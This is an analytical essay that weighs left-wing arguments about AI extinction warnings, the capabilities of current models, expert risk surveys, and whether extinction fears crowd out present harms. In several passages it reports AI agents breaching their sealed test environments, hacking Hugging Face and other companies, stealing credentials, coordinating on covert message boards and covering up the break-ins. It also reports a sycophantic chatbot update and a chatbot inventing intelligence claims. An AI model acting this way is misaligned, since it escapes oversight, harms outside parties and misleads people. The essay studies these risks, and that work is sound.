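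Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence that the company believes its own extinction warning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, points to the company's acknowledgement that concern about existential risk exists even "within our organization", and a company can get into serious legal trouble for misleading investors. But the law mainly punishes companies for leaving risks out, while listing one takes little effort and may defeat a lawsuit later. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of them, so the length of the list probably reflects legal caution more than the founders' fears. Nolan also reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 percent, which is stronger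 evidence of belief because he had no legal need to give an estimate.

The science writer Philip Ball accepts that the insiders are sincere and thinks this makes matters worse. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that Silicon Valley spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men who create technologies beyond everyone else's comprehension, so successfully that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". On this account, the agreement of a thousand sincere researchers may count as only one opinion, because they learned it from one another. That is a reasonable suspicion about any small community whose members read the same blogs. The way to check it is to see what informed people outside the community think.

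In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) considers it a waste of time to debate whether the executives are sincere. She focuses on who benefits, and argues that the people who profit from the AI boom will probably also profit from investment in AI safety. She adds that the warnings came just as opposition to data centres was growing across party lines. But they also came within weeks of the break-ins, so the timing fits both explanations.

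### Does a bad motive make it false?

A motive to exaggerate can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. Suppose a reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent. If AI executives would issue the same warning whether or not it were true, the reader's estimate should stay at 2 percent. Suppose instead that the warning comes from a scientist with nothing to sell, who is three times as likely to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't. The odds then go from 2 against 98 to 6 against 98, or about 6 percent. Neither warning lowers the reader's estimate, so a critic who wants to lower it needs evidence about the technology.

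Phillips makes the same point without the numbers when he writes that the plausibility of criti-hype "should not substitute for examining evidence". He concedes that it is reasonable to suspect another round of hype, because many of the people now fretting about AI seem to come from the same corner of Silicon Valley that promoted crypto, blockchain and Mark Zuckerberg's Metaverse, all of which were expensive and came to nothing. He uses the fable of the boy who cried wolf to remind critics that wolves exist. The fable also gives people who fear AI a reason to object to exaggeration. The boy's earlier lies stopped the villagers from coming when a wolf did arrive, and every inflated claim about AI makes the next warning easier to ignore.

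A long run of false alarms is some reason to doubt the next one, and Phillips perhaps gives this too little attention. But the record he cites is hard to interpret. The millennium bug was a real fault that programmers spent years repairing, although countries that did much less about it also had few problems. Extinction adds another difficulty, because nobody would be left to record an alarm that came true. Anyone able to look back will find that every prediction of human extinction has been wrong so far, whether people were never in danger or were very lucky.

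Phillips also argues that many of those calling for precautions are independent academics, regulators and whistleblowers, including dozens of researchers with no financial stake. This is the right kind of evidence, but some of it concerns dangers other than extinction, such as the Bank of England governor's worry about banks. For extinction, the best disinterested witnesses are probably Bengio, who is a professor, and Hinton, who told the BBC in September that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent was "not unreasonable". Ball complains that interviewers assume the people who made the technology know best. He has a point, because knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone good at forecasting the end of civilisation. That is a reason to give Hinton's number less weight, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

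Independent experts have interests too. AI safety charities raise money from people who fear AI, which fits Vinsel's description of criticism that "feeds on" hype. Critics of hype also have books and newsletters to sell. If we ruled out everyone with something to gain, there would be hardly anyone left to ask.

The behavior of AI systems is therefore better evidence than anyone's testimony. Futrelle describes a 91-page report by researchers from outside OpenAI on the Hugging Face attack. They found that the agents had also tried to cover up the break-in, and had left behind tens of thousands of messages showing what they did. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The percentage is only her impression, and she has worked in AI safety for years, but the messages don't depend on anyone's motives. Seymour responds to this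 sort of evidence by arguing that a language model has no goals of its own. The strength of that argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic is a business or a charity.

### If the hype went away

Some writers on the left think exposing hype is a poor use of socialists' time, whether or not the hype is real. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, define AI hype as a promise that a tool can do something it can't. Calling something hype is therefore a technical claim, and they think the main problems with AI are political. They write that "hardly any problem would be solved" if all the hype magically disappeared.

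They give the example of the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme, which uses AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech the government dislikes. The software is bound to flag the wrong people. If the government wants more deportations and quieter immigrants, these errors help with both, even though a critic of hype would call them a failure. People who can't predict whom the system will flag next have a reason to say nothing.

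A similar argument applies to wages. Blix and Glimmer agree with Bender and Hanna that claims about AI replacing workers are advertising to investors and employers, but add that workers hear them as a threat, much like the one in a compulsory meeting where managers say a union would ruin the company. The threat works as long as replacement seems possible. Showing paralegals that the software makes mistakes won't get them a raise, because a cheap and slightly worse substitute can still take over a market, as IKEA did with furniture.

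This is awkward for Seymour and for *The AI Con*, because it suggests that a critic could win the argument about hype and change very little. Blix and Glimmer agree with Lovely that socialists should pay attention to what the companies are trying to do, but they disagree with him about extinction. They list talk of models "plotting and scheming" among the false claims that people should go on correcting. They can treat the machines' abilities as a side issue because the harms they describe don't require very good machines. A mediocre system can hold down wages or frighten immigrants into silence. Killing everybody would take an extraordinarily capable one, so anyone who wants to know whether the extinction warning is true has to ask what the technology can do.

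## Could AI of the present kind become that dangerous?

ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that take in text and predict what comes next. Many critics on the left think no such program could wipe out humanity, because it doesn't understand or want anything. Others, like Nathan Robinson, can't see how a machine would kill everybody.

### Does it matter whether a model understands?

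Given some text, a language model calculates how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Cory Doctorow therefore calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine" (quoted in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*).

Critics who take this view usually cite the 2021 paper on stochastic parrots, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Most of that paper is about the harm language models do. The four researchers warned that ever larger models used a lot of energy and absorbed the internet's prejudices from collections of text too big for anyone to check. They also feared that readers would see meaning in fluent sentences when the program that produced them meant nothing by them.

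The claim about what models can never do comes from a paper Bender wrote a year earlier with Alexander Koller. They argued that a program trained only on the form of language "cannot in principle" learn meaning. In their illustration, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which replies usually follow which messages, though it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. The octopus can manage small talk, but when the other islander is facing an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot give a useful answer.

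Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and it replied with nonsense. Current chatbots handle the question easily. That doesn't prove they grasp meaning, since a defender of the octopus argument can say they have merely read a lot about bears. But a defender who says this has given up the prediction that such a program would be no help. The defender can still claim that chatbots don't grasp meaning, but we can no longer use that claim to predict which tasks they will fail at, and the extinction argument depends on their abilities.

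The Marxist writer Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, accepts that the two claims are separate. "It doesn't matter what LLMs can do", he writes, because the parrot critique correctly describes how they work. Yet he also cites evidence about ability, saying that ChatGPT lost at chess to a 1970s games console because it "literally cannot reason". But the console won with a tiny program that can't reason in his sense either.

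Transformer compares the autocomplete view to an old argument against global warming, that carbon dioxide makes up too little of the atmosphere, only 0.04 percent, to matter. Measurements of how the gas absorbs infrared radiation show that it does matter. Predicting the next word also sounds insignificant, but a program may need to keep track of a good deal about the world to do it well.

Developers now also train models with reinforcement learning after the stage of predicting text. In coding and mathematics, a computer can check the result, so the training rewards correct answers, not just text that sounds human. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) discusses the extinction warnings alongside OpenAI's announcement on 6 October that its AI had produced new mathematics. A model can't copy a new result from its training text.

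DeBoer has a better point about errors. He says that models' habit of inventing facts, however rare, makes them too risky for critical work because the mistakes are sudden and unpredictable. This is a good reason not to let a language model run a power grid, but somebody may do it anyway. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and skilled amateur forecasters for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asking what might cause an AI disaster that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Their most common answers were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The flaw that critics cite as evidence that AI is overrated is therefore one of the likeliest causes of a serious accident.

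### Seymour's thermostat

Richard Seymour's objection in Jacobin is about goals, and it is more careful than the autocomplete view. It has five premises.

1. A language model is a "fixed function". Training sets billions of numbers inside it, and the same numbers then turn every input into an output.
2. A fixed function has no subjectivity and no "active persistence over time", so it has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has. Any purposes it serves are those of its designers.
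3. Researchers who say a model has a goal are taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the "intentional stance". They predict its behavior by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires.
4. A goal ascribed in this way is just a summary of regular outputs, and "not a real cause" of anything.
5. Bostrom's argument needs goals that are real causes, because an unintended goal is supposed to generate others, such as staying switched on and gathering resources.

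Seymour concludes that people who fear extinction slip from the first sense of "goal" to the second without noticing.

The thermostat is a poor example for his argument. If someone opens a window on a cold day, a thermostat set to 20 degrees runs the boiler for longer. Saying that it is "trying" to keep the room at 20 degrees is shorthand for the workings of a sensor and a switch, which do cause the boiler to burn gas. If the sensor reads five degrees too low, the room will heat up to 25 degrees regardless of what the householder wanted, even though the thermostat has no desires.

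One goal can generate another in an ordinary way. When a driver asks a satnav for the airport, it "acquires the goal" of reaching the motorway, because the best route goes that way. A thermostat can't do this because it has only one thing to switch on and off. An AI agent can choose among many actions, and if stealing a password would help finish a task, its plan may include stealing one without the agent needing any new desire to steal.

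Researchers can also test whether a model's inner states cause its behavior. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found the position of the pieces encoded in the model's internal activity. When they altered that encoding, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. A board position isn't a goal, but the experiment shows that a state people ascribe to a model can correspond to something inside it that affects what it does.

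Seymour's second premise is true of a model by itself but not of an agent. Developers turn a model into an agent by running it repeatedly and giving it tools and files, so that it can read at one step what it wrote at an earlier one. Phillips notes that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they set up message boards where they could share plans, and the plans lasted as long as the boards did. The effect on Hugging Face didn't depend on whether the agents felt anything. Futrelle concedes that agents can't feel excitement, though they "certainly can act as though they do".

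Part of Seymour's argument still holds. He says the intentional stance works "in a range of tested circumstances", but nobody has tested it in the circumstances that matter most. Bostrom's treacherous turn requires a system to keep the same goal for months or years while hiding it. In the Hugging Face attack, agents used forbidden means to finish a task that people had given them, which is alarming but isn't evidence of a lasting secret goal. Phillips's argument doesn't depend on such a goal, since agents that steal credentials to finish an assigned task could do terrible damage. The argument that AI will turn on everyone does depend on a lasting goal, or on enough shorter-lived goals with similar aims to have much the same effect.

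### How capable are the models, and how well can people control them?

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and also investigated the Hugging Face attack. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a five-hour horizon may need much less than five hours to finish such a task.

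The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, reached 4 hours and 50 minutes. AXRP's podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) explains this figure. METR's original results showed horizons doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that take people far longer. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The trend could slow, but N+1's 2025 forecast that progress would stall already looks wrong.

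Those gains came on tasks with answers that a computer can check. The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Taking over the world would presumably require a lot of judgement, and nobody can give an AI millions of practice attempts at it.

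An agent that succeeds at each task half the time will also complete a plan of ten such tasks only about once in a thousand attempts. If it can try each task five times, and the attempts are independent, the plan works 73 percent of the time. An agent writing code can easily retry, but when an agent is trying to deceive people, a failed attempt may give it away. So the models' unreliability provides some protection against a secret takeover, but much less against ordinary hacking, where thousands of failures may go unpunished.

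The summer's break-ins are the best recent evidence on whether companies can control their AI agents. Futrelle says about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. Neither their instructions nor their sealed environment stopped them. Carelessness at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta's agents hacked one.

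Futrelle also points out that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence. They were persistent and well coordinated, but they left their messages behind. Ajeya Cotra worries that later swarms could hide the evidence better. The attack shows that companies can temporarily lose control of present systems, and that people could still find out and respond. Estimating the probability of extinction would require knowing how often future systems will escape, whether people will regain control, and what the systems could do in the meantime. Neither the attack nor METR's time horizons provide that information.

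### How would it kill everyone?

The usual argument is that an AI would harm people out of indifference, as in Hawking's anthill analogy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Bostrom's remark in *Superintelligence* that people are made of "conveniently located atoms", which a machine might use for something else.

That explains why a machine might do it but not how. Yudkowsky and others reply that someone playing the world chess champion can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. They are right that it's unreasonable to demand the exact plan. But everyone knows that the stronger player can force a win at chess, whereas nobody knows whether a machine could kill eight billion people, and intelligence can't overcome every physical obstacle.

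In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate damage to the climate. They concluded that each would be immensely difficult, but they could not rule it out. The AI would need an aim that led to extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to keep running without human maintenance, and enough skill at deception to avoid discovery.

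The hardest part of a sudden attack is reaching everyone. People live on remote islands and in Antarctic research stations, and some have bunkers. Killing 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people. Many of them might die later for lack of food or medicine, but a machine aiming to kill everyone would have to keep searching for survivors.

The AI would also have to survive without people, which it could do only once machines ran the power stations and chip factories. Lovely's argument about replacing labour is most relevant to this requirement.

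A slower route, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues call "gradual disempowerment", avoids both problems. In their account, humans lose control of the economy, the state and other institutions, and the danger comes from how these institutions interact. Machines could eventually take so much land and energy that people couldn't feed themselves, without anybody having planned an attack. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes one way this could begin, imagined by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. "Self-sovereign" agents would earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks like "autonomous digital corporations".

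But a slow process gives people years to notice and resist. The RAND researchers thought even the quicker threats they studied would probably leave society some time to respond. Someone who fears extinction therefore has to explain either how a fast attack would kill everyone or why people would fail to stop a slow one. Lovely's answer to the second question is more persuasive, since companies and governments that depend on AI for their income may be unwilling to switch it off, as many have been unwilling to give up fossil fuels. Even so, it is easier to imagine humans losing power than all of them dying, and the step from one to the other is the weakest part of the case.

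### What do researchers think the chance is?

The survey figure Lovely cites came from 738 researchers in 2022. The same project contacted about 20,000 researchers in October 2023, and 2,778 replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

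The 1,321 researchers who received the main question, on the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", gave a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with those of a self-selected audience at Harvard, whose mean before the event was 50.5 percent. The comparison shows how much the answers depend on who chooses to take part, although the Harvard question also asked about "unimpeded" development and came more than two years later.

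Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' objections to the 2023 survey. One common complaint, repeated in Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), is that asking people for the probability of a disaster already described to them steers them towards extreme answers. The organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that their invitation didn't mention risk, and that researchers who had rarely thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. The result therefore can't be due to worried people signing up in large numbers.

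If people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, 5 percent may just be what a cautious person says when something seems unlikely but not impossible. Another version of the question covered only extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, and its median answer was 10 percent. A narrower danger can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Different researchers answered each version, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but the result shows that the survey is imprecise. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

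Researchers have since put the same question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the typical answer was 10 percent (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The parrot theory seems to explain this result rather well, because the models were trained on text in which thousands of people discuss this number.

Individual experts' estimates range even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 percent, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some are estimates of extinction and others of a permanent loss of power, so they aren't directly comparable. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, said in September that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic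 researcher’s human extinction warning*, though people might survive such a loss.

Estimates of the risk also depend on the conditions they assume. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* includes a reported estimate by Marcus Williams of OpenAI of a 70 percent chance of extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who agreed with Williams but thought there was an 80 percent chance of a slowdown that removed the danger would put the overall risk at 14 percent, not far from Hubinger's estimate. Ball thinks it is a mistake to argue over percentages, and that critics should instead challenge the way the industry has framed the question.

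The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a more concrete outcome, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI progresses slowly until 2030, the median expert puts the chance of this at 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, those figures rise to 5 and 10 percent. The chance of extinction should be lower, since most disasters on that scale would leave survivors. Some forecasters doubted that deaths would reach a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

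The median expert gave the disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage a 62 percent chance by 2050, compared with 35 percent among the general public. These estimates support Phillips better than Lovely. They suggest that serious harm from AI is more likely than not, and that a catastrophe killing hundreds of millions is unlikely but too probable to ignore.

A larger survey seems at first to contradict this. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, and 54 percent of them saw more benefits than risks in AI, as Tech Brew (2025) reported. The survey also asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and only about 3 percent mentioned an existential threat, according to Intelligibberish. The team discusses this question in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat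 of AI?*.

The two results are compatible, because a researcher may think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation. The O'Donovan survey had a response rate of 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for the 2023 survey. It also took place in the summer of 2024, before models that reason step by step, so opinion may have shifted since. In a newer survey, more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). But the open question is closer to what divides the left, because researchers answering it said which of AI's dangers they would put first.

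## Does fear of extinction draw attention from harms happening now?

Many people on the left would object to the extinction warning even if it were sincere and the danger real, because they think it draws attention away from everything else. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told Lovely that talk of existential risk was "a play to take all the air out of the room" and prevent any meaningful action now. Her claim is partly factual, and some of it can be checked.

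### The objection

In a September 2026 essay in Jacobin, Branko Marcetic argues that the debate about rogue agents and superintelligence is largely beside the point because AI is already doing immense harm. He doesn't ask readers to ignore those possibilities, but he attributes the present harm to people forcing AI into every part of life even though it makes mistakes.

His first example is a chatbot error that nearly caused a war. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a special operations analyst used a chatbot to put together a report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* how the report caused alarm across the military. Planes had already taken off for an operation to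 board the ship when officials realised that the claim was false and called off the operation.

Marcetic's other military example is targeting. US Central Command reportedly cut the time needed to choose targets from hours to a few minutes by feeding intelligence into Maven, an AI tool from Palantir, and staff assumed Maven would catch any errors. It didn't, and Marcetic considers this a major reason the United States killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. He also blames AI targeting for much of the destruction in Gaza.

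The ship is an odd example against people who worry about extinction, because Marcetic himself says a war between the United States and China could go nuclear and threaten the survival of the species. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI can add to existential risk in this way, by worsening known dangers. An order to check a chatbot's claims before sending planes would address a present harm and slightly reduce the risk of extinction.

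Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) put more weight on timing. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a reply published on the same day as the extinction statement, they argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They thought most signatories expected runaway AI to require a scientific advance that nobody could predict, whereas governments could start reducing existing harms at once. This argument is weaker now that researchers like Hubinger think extinction could come within ten years. But Lazar, Howard and Narayanan also asked why anyone would trust a society to handle future AI if it won't do the hard work of handling today's, and that question is no easier to answer now.

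In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, written for the Law and Political Economy Project's blog, Matthew Scherer says that politicians who ought to be warning of a financial crash are "too distracted" by Silicon Valley's prophecies. Eight technology companies account for nearly 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500, so a retired teacher with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index would lose nearly $20,000 if those companies' shares halved. Technology companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres, and many of the loans fall due within a few years.

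Scherer's main example of a distracted politician is Bernie Sanders, and Scherer objects to his warnings about mass job losses as much as his warnings about extinction. On this view, most of Lovely's book is a distraction too. Scherer supports the view by saying that AI agents amplify errors and that AI hasn't made workers measurably more productive. These claims are out of date now that agents complete long software tasks. Scherer's warning about an AI bubble doesn't depend on them. He points out that a crash becomes likely even if AI transforms the economy but more slowly than investors expect.

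People outside the left make this complaint too. Writing in the business publication Semafor, Albergotti (2026) argues in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that people who blindly believe the extinction warning will miss real risks such as economic upheaval.

When these writers say attention is going to the wrong place, they could mean public concern, money and researchers, or lawmakers' time. The extinction warning could affect any one of these without affecting the others.

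### What the public worries about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives reduce public concern about immediate harms. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

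The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read the extinction headlines also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. All the groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

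One exception came in the second experiment, where the extinction headlines lowered people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the usual threshold for significance. They looked for it again in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, and found no significant effect.

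This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about attention, because survey respondents can rate every danger as serious, whereas newspapers have limited space for coverage. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts the result for individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulation.

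Warnings about extinction may also be too weak as a campaign message to draw much attention from present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that campaigns built around existential risk haven't produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rises when the messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

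After Coxon resigned, people who rarely discussed AI began asking Merchant whether it would kill them, he reports in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026). He tells them it won't, and he has often accused the industry of "doom marketing". Yet he thinks the idea may help the movement against big technology companies, because what those companies are really doing is bad enough. If he is right, a fear he considers mistaken could lead people to notice the harms he wants them to see.

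### Where the money and researchers go

Money is a better test of distraction, because a dollar spent on one cause can't be spent on another. Lovely reports that AI safety groups and start-ups received $144 million in 2022, four times the 2020 figure. He couldn't find a comparable total for AI ethics, but that field wasn't tiny. Its main conference drew just over 800 people in 2023, about twice his count of full-time safety researchers in 2022, though many people who attend a conference don't work full-time on its subject.

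Some of the best-known AI ethics groups found it easier to raise funds after the extinction statement, when they should have found it harder if safety were taking money from ethics. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for Timnit Gebru's research institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI and the public interest, including rights, democracy and workers.

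These grants show that funding didn't collapse. But interest in all aspects of AI rose after ChatGPT came out, and ethics groups might have received even more without the extinction warning.

Inside technology companies, people focused on present harms and people worried about extinction have both lost out. Lovely describes firms making deep cuts to their ethics teams, but the money didn't go to the people worried about extinction. Google DeepMind set up an ethics board that included Toby Ord, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, but it met only once, in 2015. Meanwhile, companies were investing around $200 billion a year in AI, about 1,400 times what AI safety received in 2022.

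Global poverty may be the clearest rival to AI safety for funding. Effective altruists choose between causes, and a donor who stopped funding AI safety might well give to malaria prevention instead of research on biased algorithms. At $5,000 a life, $144 million could save about 29,000 people. To do as much good for people now alive, the same money spent on AI safety would have to lower the chance of extinction by about one in 280,000. That is a small reduction, but nobody can measure whether any particular grant has achieved it. Some of the $144 million was also invested in start-ups and would never have gone to charity.

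### What lawmakers have done

Recent AI laws are not mostly about extinction, which suggests that fear of it isn't using up lawmakers' time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some forms of social scoring, regulates AI used in hiring and lending, and places extra duties on the makers of the most powerful models. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes.

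California is a useful test because its legislature has passed bills on both catastrophic risks and present harms. In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks, but signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including some on deepfakes. A year later, he signed a law on the most advanced models and another on companion chatbots, two weeks apart. The fight over SB 1047 took up a lot of lobbying and press coverage, but it doesn't seem to have stopped the legislature from acting on present harms.

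Critics have better evidence from international meetings. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions on risk were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one was about AI's effects on society. The organisers said that other bodies were already dealing with present harms. That is a fair reason for one summit to focus on other risks, but not for every summit to do so.

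A law can also leave out present harms through the way it defines its targets, which was Myers West's complaint about the size threshold in Biden's order. Markus Anderljung of GovAI told Lovely that he wanted some rules for today's most capable models too, but thought it would be "a lot more politically viable" to regulate systems that didn't exist yet. He is probably right, because a rule that affects nobody today has few opponents. Such a rule also lets a politician appear to act on AI without inconveniencing any company. This version of Myers West's objection is more convincing than the claim that lawmakers have forgotten about present harms.

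### Lovely's reply

Lovely answers with the "reformer" position, that the same competition and concentrated power cause both present harms and possible catastrophes. In *Obsolete* he adds a third cause, that hardly anyone can hold AI companies to account. Reformers take AI's potential more seriously than the critics do. They also doubt that better engineering alone will make AI safe, a hope some in AI safety have held. AI Reform, a website that promotes the book and its ideas, calls governance "the essential lever".

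Harms with the same cause may still need different remedies, however. Petrol cars cause both road deaths and global warming, but seat belts do nothing for the climate. Lovely compares a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide with a superintelligence that escapes human control. He still has to show that the same rules would help with both, which is hard with such different dangers.

### One rule for a suicide and an escape?

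Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had discouraged him from confiding in his family and that the company had rushed the model's safety tests to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death but has said its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

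If the parents are right about the rush, competition played a part, as Lovely would expect. There may also be a technical link with loss of control. In the same month, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively, and later said it had given too much weight to their short-term feedback. A system trained to win approval may tell a desperate person what they want to hear. AI safety researchers would see that as a small alignment failure, because the system was trained for approval when the intended goal was to help.

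A rule could require independent testing before a company releases a model. Testers could pose as a distressed teenager in long conversations and check whether the model tries to get around its monitors. Such testing might have helped Raine, but it would have come too late for Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it were running in an internal OpenAI test. To cover both cases, the rule would have to apply whenever a company starts using a model internally, and again before the company releases it to the public.

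Letting victims sue works better for Raine's case than for extinction. His parents can take OpenAI to court, and the company can afford to pay them, but nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

A duty to report serious incidents would fit both cases much better. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of possible suicidal plans or intent. The public knows this because OpenAI chose to publish it, and knows about the German wiki hack only because Reuters found out. A reporting rule would require the company to disclose both, and regulators could then look for a pattern before more people were hurt.

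California already uses this approach, but through two laws. Its 2025 law on advanced models requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so one teenager's death is far below that threshold. The state's companion chatbot law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to file yearly reports from July 2027. A single law could cover both if it defined an incident broadly enough. Aviation authorities similarly investigate near misses as well as fatal crashes.

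People in both communities already agree on protecting whistleblowers. Lovely notes that Gebru, a critic of the AI safety community, has called for it, and so has GovAI. An employee who knows that a chatbot is harming teenagers needs much the same protection as one who knows that an agent has escaped.

### Where the two agendas compete

Lovely blames both competition and concentrated power, but reducing one can make the other worse. If governments merged the leading AI companies into a single project, the companies would stop racing each other, but whoever ran the project would have enormous power. Breaking the companies up would spread that power among more competitors, but each would have a reason to hurry. Lazar and colleagues warned in 2023 that the rules industry leaders were proposing for rogue AI would "further cement their power".

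The same conflict arises when a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers set by training) so that anyone can run the model. Researchers studying bias can then examine it, and small firms don't have to rent one from OpenAI. But the company can't take the weights back if the model turns out to be dangerous. Someone mainly worried about monopoly will tend to favour publication, while someone mainly worried about extinction will want to forbid it for the most capable models.

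Regulators also have limited staff. An agency with 100 inspectors could send them all to the handful of companies building the most advanced models, or to some of the thousands of employers, banks and police forces using ordinary models. A program that wrongly refuses people loans may be tiny by current standards, so an inspector looking for dangerous superintelligence would have no reason to examine it.

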